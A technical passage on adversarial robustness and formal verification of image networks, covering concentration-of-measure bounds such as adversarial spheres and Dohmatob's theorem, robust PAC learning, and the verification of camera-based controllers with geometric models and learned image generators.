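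Researchers who study small perturbations make such an assumption, namely that nearby inputs share a label. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that Wolpert's averaging no longer applies under this assumption, because it includes datasets in which small changes alter the label. In the example, suppose that inputs at a distance of 1 must have the same label. Then 2 must be an A, and 11 and 12 must match, so only the rows A, A, A and A, B, B remain. The copier now averages 2 correct answers and the contrarian averages 1.

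Part of the theorem still holds. The assumption relates 11 to 12 but neither of them to the training input, so every learner is still right about 11 only half the time on average. Robustness around 11 requires being right about both 11 and 12, and the same limit applies: the copier is right about both in one of the two rows, and no learner can do better. Nearness therefore helps only close to known examples, and elsewhere a learner's accuracy depends entirely on the distribution.

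*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) connects the theorem to attacks in another way. Altering inputs from one distribution produces a second distribution, and a model's accuracy on the altered inputs is its ordinary accuracy on that second distribution. The theorem implies that every model has distributions on which it performs poorly, but it doesn't identify them, so it can't show whether a realistic attack produces one.

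Goodfellow and Papernot thought attackers might have a fundamental advantage, because predicting the right answer for new inputs is inherently difficult, or defenders might have one for a broad set of problems.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the question using an invented task in which the distribution and every true label are known exactly. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, both centered at the origin, with every direction equally likely. Each point's label is the sphere it lies on.

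The legitimate inputs are therefore exactly the points on the two spheres. A perfect classifier is also easy to write by hand, since it only has to compute a point's distance from the origin and compare it with, say, 1.15.

Gilmer and colleagues instead trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. They then searched for errors near random points with the kind of step-by-step attack used in adversarial training, modified to put the point back on its sphere after every step. The altered point is still a valid input with the same true label, so any mistake the attack finds is a real one. With altered photographs, researchers have to assume that the label has not changed.

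The attack found mistakes on the inner sphere, and the average distance from a random point to the nearest one it found was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical point therefore had a mistake nearby, even though mistakes were too rare to appear among 20 million random points. In spaces with fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no mistakes.

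### Why rare errors are close to most points

A point on the inner sphere has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√500, or 0.045. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate follows almost exactly a bell curve with that standard deviation, so about 99% of the sphere has a first coordinate between −0.115 and 0.115. Nearly all of the sphere is therefore close to its equator, whichever direction is north.

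Suppose that a classifier makes all its mistakes in a cap around the north pole, where the first coordinate is greater than t. Let μ be the cap's share of the sphere, d the number of dimensions, and z the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability μ. The cap has the share μ when

t ≈ z/√d.

A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so it has to move about z/√d to reach the cap. For μ = 1%, z is 2.33, and with d = 500 the distance is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

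If the mistakes formed some other shape, they would only be closer. In the plane, a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area. A similar isoperimetric inequality holds on the sphere, where a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it among all sets with the same share of the surface. The average distance to the nearest mistake is therefore at most about z/√d for every classifier, whatever its design or training data. The sphere has a property called concentration of measure, which means that any set that isn't too small is close to nearly every point.

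| Error rate on the inner sphere | z | Limit on average distance, d = 500 | Limit on average distance, d = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.057 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.104 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.233 | 0.023 |
| Zero | – | no limit | no limit |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to one in ten million, only slightly more than doubles the distance. But the bound places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors.

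Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest mistake was close to the bound. These networks were already about as robust as their accuracy allowed, so a different design with the same error rate would have been little more robust.

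### A network with no errors

One of the three designs can solve the task perfectly. It rotates the input, squares the new coordinates and computes

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀².

If the total is below 1, the classifier labels the point "inner", and otherwise "outer". The point where the inner sphere meets the first axis has a total of α₁, so α₁ must not exceed 1. The corresponding point on the outer sphere has a total of 1.3² × α₁, or 1.69α₁, so α₁ must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The same holds for the other axes, and the classifier is right on every point of both spheres if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between these limits.

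With an unlimited supply of points, training found coefficients within the limits. With only a million training points, it produced a network that also made no errors on 20 million test points, although 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the limits (394, according to a figure caption). A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low largely cancel out. An attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient is outside the limits.

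Testing could not distinguish the perfect network from the flawed one, but checking 500 numbers does so immediately. Apart from rounding, this check guarantees what Goodfellow and Papernot wanted, that the network is correct on every legitimate input. The check is possible here because the legitimate inputs can be described exactly and the network is very simple.

Ordinary training may not preserve this perfection. When Gilmer and colleagues started from correct coefficients and continued training, the average loss on test points fell, but the attack could find mistakes again after 1,000 steps. Training can lower the average loss by increasing confidence on typical points, even when this causes mistakes on very rare ones.

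*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier for this task in another way, using the distances between points. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart.

### Dohmatob's theorem

The argument about caps requires concentration, but not necessarily spheres. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a version for a wide family of distributions and called it the "Strong No Free Lunch Theorem". Its assumption, Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, applies to the distribution P of the inputs in one class. For every other distribution Q,

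W(Q, P) ≤ σ√(2 KL(Q‖P)).

Here W is the root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn P into Q, and KL measures how easily one can tell samples of Q from samples of P. The inequality means that a distribution that is statistically similar to P must also be close to it in space. The constant σ acts as the class's noise level. A bell-shaped cloud satisfies the inequality with σ equal to its standard deviation in the widest direction, and a sphere of radius r satisfies it with σ = r/√(d − 1). A class made of two separate clumps does not satisfy it, because moving a little probability from one clump to the other is hard to detect even though that probability moves a long way.

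The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that a classifier gets a share μ of the class wrong. Let E be the set of these inputs, and let F be the set of inputs further than ε from E. Restricting P to E gives a distribution whose KL from P is ln(1/μ), so by the assumption it lies within

ε* = σ√(2 ln(1/μ))

of P. In the same way, P restricted to F lies within σ√(2 ln(1/P(F))) of P. Since E and F are at least ε apart, these two distances must add up to at least ε. Rearranging gives, for ε above ε*,

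P(F) ≤ exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)).

P(F) is the classifier's robust accuracy on this class, so robust accuracy falls very quickly once the attacker can move inputs further than ε*. Dohmatob also shows that the average distance to an error is at most ε* + σ√(π/2). For the inner sphere with a 1% error rate, this general bound is 0.19, which is looser than the 0.10 from the direct calculation.

Like the bound for spheres, the theorem does not apply to perfect classifiers. Despite its name, it also differs in kind from Wolpert's theorem, since Wolpert averages over all labellings while Dohmatob fixes one distribution and covers every imperfect classifier on it. Dohmatob counts an attack as successful whenever the output differs from the original label. If two classes are close together, some of these attacks may change the input enough that the new output is correct.

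Dohmatob adds a version for the max-norm, in which the critical size shrinks by a further factor of √d, but this version is false in general. Suppose the inputs form a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the classifier errs when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. A typical input becomes an error only if its first coordinate rises by about 2.33. Changing the other coordinates doesn't help the attacker, so the required max-norm change is about 2.33 in any number of dimensions.

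This also weakens the evidence from Dohmatob's experiment on real data, which used the max-norm. A network with 98% accuracy on MNIST lost robust accuracy slowly at first and then quickly as the allowed change grew. Dohmatob takes the sharp fall as a sign that the theory may apply to MNIST, but notes that a larger study would be needed. However, one vulnerable network could produce such a curve even if a much more robust one existed.

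### Noise around real photographs

It is hard to check whether real photographs satisfy an assumption like Talagrand's. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided the problem by adding noise with a known distribution. They took a photograph and changed every pixel value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Concentration holds exactly for the resulting cloud of noisy copies around the photograph. They assumed the noise leaves the true label unchanged.

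If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary is σz away from the original photograph. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, away from the original. An attacker who can choose the direction therefore needs to move the photograph only about 1/24 as far to reach the boundary.

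Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how well this prediction works for them. They tested networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some trained on noisy pictures and one trained to resist attacks. For each picture, they found the amount of noise that makes the network wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. On most pictures, the distance to that error was roughly what a flat boundary would give.

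The match is only approximate. One ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the predicted distance to a "poodle" error is 0.246. An attack found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at only 0.024.

For noisy copies, the isoperimetric inequality for bell curves also guarantees that the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most σz for any classifier. The five networks tested were close to this limit. The guarantee doesn't extend to the original photograph, which lies at the centre of the cloud and is unlike a typical noisy copy. Errors were also close to the originals, but this was observed only in the networks tested.

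These results turn part of the question of why attacks succeed into one of why networks make ordinary mistakes on noisy inputs, where generalisation matters again. A CIFAR-10 network trained on pictures with noise of 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. This difference looks much like the robust generalisation gap, although nobody chose the noise to cause errors.

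### Measuring concentration in image collections

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere bound as "a warning about geometry" and not a proof that robustness is impossible for real images. Whether the warning applies depends on how concentrated real images are, and Gilmer and colleagues had evidence that MNIST is less concentrated than a sphere. Points on a sphere vary equally in all directions, but most of the variation in MNIST is in about 100 of its 784 directions. A set of errors at the far end of the most variable direction can therefore be far from most digits. They found such a set that contains 1% of the images at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone did not force its errors to be so close.

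Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. For a given ordinary error rate α and radius ε, they look for a set that contains at least a share α of the pictures, with as few pictures as possible within ε of it. If a classifier made its mistakes exactly in that set, its error rate under attack would be the share of pictures in the set or within ε of it. For the max-norm, they draw boxes around dense clusters of pictures and treat everything outside the boxes as the error set. They compared these sets with the best-known robust networks of the time.

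| | Ordinary error rate | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255: trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255: set found by the method | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| MNIST, radius 0.3: trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, radius 0.3: set found by the method | 1.35% | 8.28% |

On CIFAR-10, the network's error rate under attack was 53%. Concentration accounts for a rate of at most about 29%, and a better search might lower that figure, so the rest must have another cause. On MNIST the two rates are close, so the network may have been near the limit for its accuracy, although the search may also have missed sets that give a lower figure.

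The sets describe where a classifier could make its mistakes, but Mahloujifar and colleagues did not build such a classifier and warn that training one might be infeasible. Later progress suggests that much of the gap on CIFAR-10 was avoidable. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on synthetic pictures has an error rate of 6.3% on ordinary pictures and 26.3% under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues had found a set with a similar ordinary error rate, 5.9%, but a rate of only 18.1% under attack, so concentration still doesn't explain all of the remaining errors.

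### Data packed into small volumes

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are tightly concentrated. An input is safe against changes of size up to ε only if the classifier gives the same answer at every point within ε of it. The safe inputs for each answer therefore lie in a smaller region inside the one where the classifier gives that answer. In many dimensions, shrinking a region this way removes nearly all of its volume. For example, a ball of radius 1 in 500 dimensions that loses 0.1 from its radius keeps only 0.9⁵⁰⁰ of its volume, or about 10⁻²³. If a classifier is robust, at least one class must therefore have almost all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

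Packing is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues also prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is packed into its own region and that region barely overlaps the other classes' regions, even after those are expanded by 2ε. The classifier assigns each class's label to all points within ε of its region.

They illustrate this with a single sphere. Class A lies in a cap within 0.1 of the north pole, with all distances from the pole between 0 and 0.1 equally likely, and class B is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of class B is near the equator, far from the cap. A flat cut along the cap's edge separates the classes perfectly, and a change of 0.01 can alter the answer for only about a tenth of class A. If class A were spread evenly over the cap instead, nearly all of it would be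 within 0.01 of the edge, where the same change could alter the answer.

Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2018 that even perfect classifiers are vulnerable to attack if no class is packed too densely. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured packing in three image collections, one of seeds, one of food and one AI-generated. For each class, they computed the volume of a box that contains all its images. An average value for the seed classes corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ at 32 by 32 pixels and about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰ at 96 by 96 pixels. With volumes this small, the 2018 lower bound on the probability of a successful attack falls below zero and gives no information.

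The volumes are rough estimates because each seed class had only 300 original pictures, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expanded to about 30,000 by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. Real seeds vary more than these altered copies, so the true volumes are probably larger. The researchers also could not check whether the classes are far enough apart, although the wide spacing between CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes gives some reason to think they are.

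Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked networks at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. For one network trained to resist attacks, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of seed pictures fell from 0.000667 to 0.0000219, a factor of 30. But the largest pictures contain 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total Euclidean change implied by these figures rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2. The attack became easier only in that it could spread a similar total change over more pixels, which makes the change harder to see.

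The spheres show the same pattern when scaled so that a typical coordinate has size 1. As the number of dimensions grows, the nearest error stays about z away, while the change per coordinate shrinks. The similarity doesn't prove a common cause, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or the design of the networks is responsible.

### Which side has the advantage

Neither of the two outcomes that Goodfellow and Papernot imagined holds for every problem. Attackers have a fundamental advantage over any classifier that makes even rare errors when the data are spread out, as on the spheres, but robust classifiers exist when classes are tightly packed and well separated. The measurements on photographs suggest that real images fit the second case but do not prove it. It remains possible that no model will ever be fully robust and accurate, though no theorem establishes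 this for real images. The impossibility results also do not prevent verification, since a verifier can still report the errors.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that, in the worst case over distributions, learning to classify correctly throughout the neighbourhoods of new inputs takes at most a constant factor more examples than learning to classify the inputs themselves correctly. Omar Montasser independently proved the main case slightly earlier. The result counts against Goodfellow and Papernot's idea that an attacker's advantage might come from the statistical difficulty of predicting new inputs.

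The theorem concerns tasks with two labels and a chosen family of classifiers. The family's VC dimension v is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. In the simplest case, some member of the family is right throughout the neighbourhood of every input. With m training examples, the learner's robust error rate is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

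(v + ln(1/δ))/m.

The neighbourhoods can have any shape, as long as the learner knows them. If no member of the family is perfect, a similar result compares the learner with the best member.

The learner trains many classifiers, each on a random selection of about half the examples, and predicts by majority vote. Suppose the vote is wrong at some point in the neighbourhood of a left-out example. Then at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong at that point, while every classifier trained with it is correct there. The classifiers' mistakes therefore show which examples each one did not see. If there were many such left-out examples, the classifiers would produce more patterns of mistakes than a family with VC dimension v allows. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that there can be at most 60v such examples, however large the training set. A new input is like a left-out example,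 so the error rate falls in proportion to 1/m.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that robust learning can need far more data, because that finding concerned a particular distribution, while the new theorem compares the hardest cases. The bound is also of little practical use for large networks because their VC dimension is so high.

The theorem leaves the computational problem of finding each classifier in the vote, which must have the fewest possible robust errors on its training examples. Adversarial training only approximates a solution, because its attacks can miss errors. Even counting a ReLU network's robust errors exactly requires deciding whether each example's neighbourhood contains a mistake, which is the NP-complete problem that verifiers must solve.

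## A road-camera network checked on every image it can receive

Goodfellow and Papernot asked for a definition of the inputs that a system should get right and a technique that guarantees correct predictions on all of them. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, provided both for a small network that estimates a camera's position from a picture of a road. Their proof compares the network's output with the true answer for every picture the modelled camera can take, including pictures nobody has generated, and it uses no reference points.

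### From positions to pictures

The method starts from situations in the world instead of pixels. A state is a short list of numbers that describes one situation, and the state space S contains every state the network has to handle. Here the world is a road with a centreline and two side lines, one 50 units to each side of it. The camera's height is fixed, so two numbers describe a state: the camera's sideways offset from the centreline, between −40 and 40 units, and its viewing angle, between −60 and 60 degrees.

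An observation process, g, gives the pictures the camera could take from each state. Here, g traces a line from each pixel through the camera's focal point to the road or the sky, and assigns the pixel the brightness of the point the line reaches. The result is a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

A picture is feasible, and so a legitimate input for this task, if some state in S can produce it. The network is meant to report the offset and angle, so the state that produced a picture gives the true answer. If two states can produce the same picture, the picture has two right answers, and Yang and Rinard measure the network's error from the one further from its output.

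The network has to compute the position from the picture. Yang and Rinard can specify this task without already having a perfect solution to it, because they only need to compute the picture from the position, which is easy. This doesn't work for handwritten digits, because nobody has a formula that produces every possible 7 from a few numbers.

### The five steps of Tiler

The algorithm, called Tiler, checks the whole state space piece by piece.

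1. It cuts the state space into small rectangles, or tiles.
2. For each tile, it finds the lowest and highest true answers, l and u. For the offset, these are simply two edges of the tile.
3. It computes a box of pictures that contains every picture the camera can take from the tile.
4. A verifier finds limits l′ and u′ on the network's output over the whole box.
5. The error bound for the tile is e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

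Suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, and the verifier proves that the network's answer lies between 9.7 and 10.6 for every picture in the box. The answer can then be too high by at most 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6 and too low by at most 10.1 − 9.7 = 0.4, so the error bound is 0.6.

The third step connects the state space to the pixels. As the camera moves within a tile, the line from each pixel sweeps over a patch of the scene, and the darkest and brightest points in that patch give the pixel's range. The 1,024 ranges together form the box. The box resembles a max-norm ball, but each pixel's range has its own width, which comes from the geometry rather than an arbitrary choice of ε.

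Every state that could have produced a feasible picture lies in some tile, so the true answer for that state is between the tile's l and u. The picture lies in the tile's box, so the network's answer is between l′ and u′. The two answers therefore differ by at most the tile's e, and the largest e over all tiles limits the error on every feasible picture.

The boxes also contain many pictures that no camera position could produce, because each pixel can vary within its range independently of the others. These extra pictures can make the bound looser than necessary, but the bound still holds.

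### The proved error limits

Yang and Rinard trained the network on 130,000 generated pictures. They divided the state space into 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. For each tile, they solved four optimisation problems to find the lowest and highest values of each of the two outputs. Solving all 3.84 million problems took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over half a second of processor time per problem.

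They also sampled positions within every tile and recorded the network's largest actual errors, which shows how tight the proved limits are.

| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Range of true answers | 80 units | 120° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units | 4.08° |
| Proved limit for all feasible pictures | 12.66 units | 7.13° |
| Proved limit for 99% of the state space | 2.65 units | 3.69° |

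The proved bounds on the network's error across all feasible pictures are 15.8% of the range for the offset and 5.9% for the angle. The true worst offset error is between 9.12 and 12.66 units, so even a perfect verifier could not have proved a bound below 9.12. The network does make large errors in most of the tiles with large bounds.

An error of 12.66 units is a quarter of the distance from the centreline to a side line, which may be too much for steering a car. The proof shows that the network is correct to within that tolerance, but an engineer would still have to decide whether it is acceptable. The 99% figure also gives every position equal weight, though a real vehicle would spend more time in some than in others.

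Smaller tiles give tighter bounds because both the range of true answers and the box of pictures shrink, but they create more verification problems to solve. Very large tiles are also slow to verify because more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within each box. Yang and Rinard therefore also tried starting with tiles of 0.2 and splitting one only when its bound was too loose or the verifier ran out of time. This proved errors of at most 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees for 99.7% of the state space in about 9 hours. A uniform grid fine enough to match that coverage took 45.5 hours.

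The method also works with other sensors. A second network classifies a sign as a square, a triangle or a circle using distance readings from 32 by 32 laser beams. The readings contain random noise with no upper limit, so no finite box is certain to contain them all. Yang and Rinard widened each range by five standard deviations, so a whole set of readings falls inside its box with a probability above 99.9%. For readings inside their boxes, they proved the network right on up to 98.6% of the state space, including every position where the sign is a triangle.

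### The cost of more variables

The number of tiles depends on the number of state variables, not the number of pixels, so the method can handle pictures with 1,024 pixels. But a more detailed world needs more state variables, and checking it soon takes too long. If each added variable is cut into 100 cells and each tile takes as long as before, every added variable multiplies the total time by 100.

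| State variables | Tiles | Time on the same 40 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 960,000 | 15 hours |
| 3 | 96 million | 1,500 hours, or about two months |
| 4 | 9.6 billion | 150,000 hours, or about 17 years |

A verifier that is 100 times faster could handle only one more variable in the same time. Camera height and daylight brightness would add two, and a car ahead would add several more for its position, size and colour. Splitting tiles only where necessary reduces the computation, sometimes by a lot, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables if most tiles need splitting along every variable.

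### Pictures outside the model

The proof covers only the modelled road and the modelled camera. A real road has cracks, shadows and puddles, and a real lens blurs and distorts, so most real photographs are probably not feasible in the exact sense. The network might still answer correctly on them, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem applies only to feasible pictures, so it would help to know whether each new picture is feasible. In the first version of their paper, Yang and Rinard knew of no tractable way to test this. In the revised version, they still call an exact test hard, because no explicit description of the set of feasible pictures exists, but they offer an approximate test. The program keeps all the boxes from the proof and accepts a new picture if it lies in any of them. Since the network's error on a feasible picture can't exceed the proved limit, the program needs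 to check only the tiles near the network's answer, which reduces the average time from 1.04 to 0.04 seconds per picture.

Yang and Rinard tried the test on 500 feasible pictures, 500 with random noise added to every pixel, and 500 of a different road, which was wider and had a double centreline. The test sorted all 1,500 correctly. The feasible pictures were certain to pass because the boxes are constructed to contain every feasible picture, so only the other two groups could have exposed an error. A picture can lie in a box without being feasible. The network's answer is then still within the limits proved for that tile, but the picture may not show a road from that position, or any road at all.

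### Learned generators in place of geometry

Few scenes are simple enough to describe with hand-written geometry. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognise all images with a car five metres ahead. Nobody can define that set of images mathematically, because they depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. Cai, Fan and Bak instead require the network to recognise all images that a particular image generator can produce for a car five metres ahead. The generator is itself a neural network, so a verifier can analyse it.

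*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. Its generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The generator takes four numbers. Two describe the aircraft's state, which consists of its distance from the centreline and its heading error. The other two are latent variables, which account for differences between images taken from the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

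The controller receives an image of 8 by 16 pixels, estimates the distance p and heading error θ, and sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Sydney Katz and colleagues joined the generator to the controller to make a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They divided the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the range of possible steering angles in each. They used this range and the equations of motion to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next, then repeated the calculation for each following step.

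The result is a guarantee about the aircraft's path, which Reluplex had left to future work. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it ends up near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof also shows that the aircraft never leaves the runway from most starting positions. The exceptions are mostly starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

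### What the guarantee assumes about the generator

These guarantees hold for the images that the generator can produce. To extend them to a real camera, one has to assume that the generator can come close to every image the camera might take. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) states the assumption as a formula. Let h(s, ω) be the real image in state s under conditions ω, such as the lighting, and let g(s, z) be the generated image with latent variables z. For every s and ω, there must be some z with

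‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

If ε is greater than zero, the verifier must also check every image within distance ε of each generated image. Sydney Katz and colleagues checked only the generated images and left combining them with noise to future work.

The assumption covers every future image, but the generator learned from a finite sample. The problem that Goodfellow and Papernot described therefore remains, and now concerns whether the generator generalises, which the proof about the controller does not establish.

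The runway example shows how the assumption can fail. One of the generators that Sydney Katz and colleagues trained seemed to produce only images taken between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on it would not have covered the controller's behaviour when a dash is in view. The team chose a better generator, but its images often had visible flaws when a latent variable was near either end of its range, −1 to 1. They narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8, which removed those images from the guarantee.

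To measure coverage, they used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each of the 10,000 training images. This exposed the generator that left out the dashes and showed that cutting the range did little harm to coverage. But all the training images came from a flight simulator and one 200-metre stretch of runway. Even a perfect score would show only that the generator covers images already collected.

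### Braking for a stopped car

Cai and colleagues applied the approach to a harder problem, in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. They divided the possible states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Simulations found a crash starting in each of 3,463 cells. The verifier proved 2,669 cells safe and left the other 3,868 undecided.

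Rounding left many of the cells undecided. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and the simplest version of the analysis rounds the car's possible positions outwards to whole cells after each step. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels only 1.5 centimetres in that time, but the analysis has to allow for it being anywhere in the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. After enough steps, even a distant, almost stationary car appears able to crash. Treating several steps as one large network reduces the rounding, but the verifier then takes longer, and three steps at a time was the practical limit.

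Latent variables add to the difficulty. Yuang Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that these variables have no physical meaning, so researchers have to choose wide ranges for them that include far more images than the camera would ever take. Their generator has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each state. They trained it to reproduce the parts of the picture that affect the controller's actions, because errors elsewhere do little harm.

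This made larger state spaces manageable. One test was CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and the state has four variables. Splitting each cell along the variable that most affected the controller's actions reduced the undecided share of the starting states from 21.88% to 8.18% within a fixed amount of computing. Verification with four variables is therefore sometimes feasible, despite the 17-year estimate for a uniform grid. But with one image per state, the generator can't represent changes in lighting or weather. The formula above then has no choice of z, so a single image has to be close to every real image from that state.

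Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the latent variables but make each one represent a measurable physical condition, such as the lighting, with a stated range. A proof over those ranges covers a set of conditions that an engineer can read and question. They also improve the verifier, partly by working backwards from the crash to find the states that could lead to it. The table compares the results on the 10,000 cells of the braking problem.

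| Image generator | Verification by | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| The same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Generator with physical variables, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the crashes are unavoidable. At the strongest braking in the model, 7.93 metres per second squared, a car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2 × 7.93) metres to stop. In about 32% of the grid, the car starts too close to stop under any controller, and the verifier found crashes from about 35% of the cells. Nearly all of the undecided cells in the last row are ones Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed.

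The only complete result, in the second row, uses the less faithful kind of generator. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the greyscale GAN scored 0.449 against pictures it had not trained on. The colour generator with physical variables scored 0.823 and has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the earlier work's colour GAN. An incomplete proof that uses the better images may therefore be more informative about a real car than a complete proof that uses the poorer ones. Even the better images imitate a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a camera. They also replaced the colour version's original perception network with one that is easier to verify.

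*Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses a Gaussian splat scene, a middle option between hand-written geometry and a learned generator. Such a scene represents a place as many small, soft-edged blobs, usually reconstructed from photographs. The method computes limits on every image that a camera could take while moving and turning within a continuous range. As in Tiler, the images are computed from the camera's position rather than from latent variables, but the scene can be much more realistic than three lines on a road. The limits apply only to the reconstructed scene, so they don't cover anything that has changed since the photographs were taken.

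### A LEGO road without a camera model

Without a model of how states produce images, verification has to rely on the available pictures. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*. They built a track from LEGO road plates, placed a small robot car at various positions on it and took 385 photographs with the car's camera under various lighting conditions. Their network takes a 112 by 112 pixel greyscale version of a photograph and predicts the coordinates of the centre of the path. The task is much like Yang and Rinard's, but the images come from a real camera.

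They tried to verify only local robustness. For a photograph x₀, the property requires that

‖N(x₀) − N(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where N is the network and both distances are max-norms. Like other stability properties, this one does not refer to the true answer.

They did not obtain a useful proof even of this. Two verifiers, one of them Reluplex, could not read the network because it contained unsupported operations. A third stopped with an error, and a fourth returned no verdict. They found that α,β-CROWN would need modification to suit networks that output numbers instead of classes. A sixth tool produced limits on the output. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the limits allowed a horizontal coordinate anywhere from 9 to 107 in a picture 112 pixels wide. With changes of 0.01, they covered the whole picture.

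Bukhari and colleagues take these wide limits as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the limits may be wide only because the tool's bounds are loose, like the simple bounds in the two-neuron example. Training the network with the robustness property as an extra goal made it more stable under attack, but the limits at 0.001 were no narrower.

Bukhari and colleagues explain that specifying the right regions of input is difficult except in simple problems with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks. Researchers therefore usually verify properties around the data they have, which leads to "the lack of real guarantees for unseen data". Goodfellow and Papernot described the same limitation, and it applies to the LEGO project. The project also had a second problem. A camera model like Yang and Rinard's would have specified which images to cover, but the verifiers could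 not establish useful limits around even one photograph.

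## Checking whole regions without labelled examples

The LEGO project's attempts to prove stability started from labelled pictures, but such a proof doesn't have to. A verifier can check every pair of nearby inputs in a domain before anyone uses the system, or the system can compute a certificate for each input as it arrives. Researchers have also trained several networks for one task and measured how far the networks disagree anywhere in a domain. These methods cover inputs nobody has collected, but none uses the right answers for those inputs.

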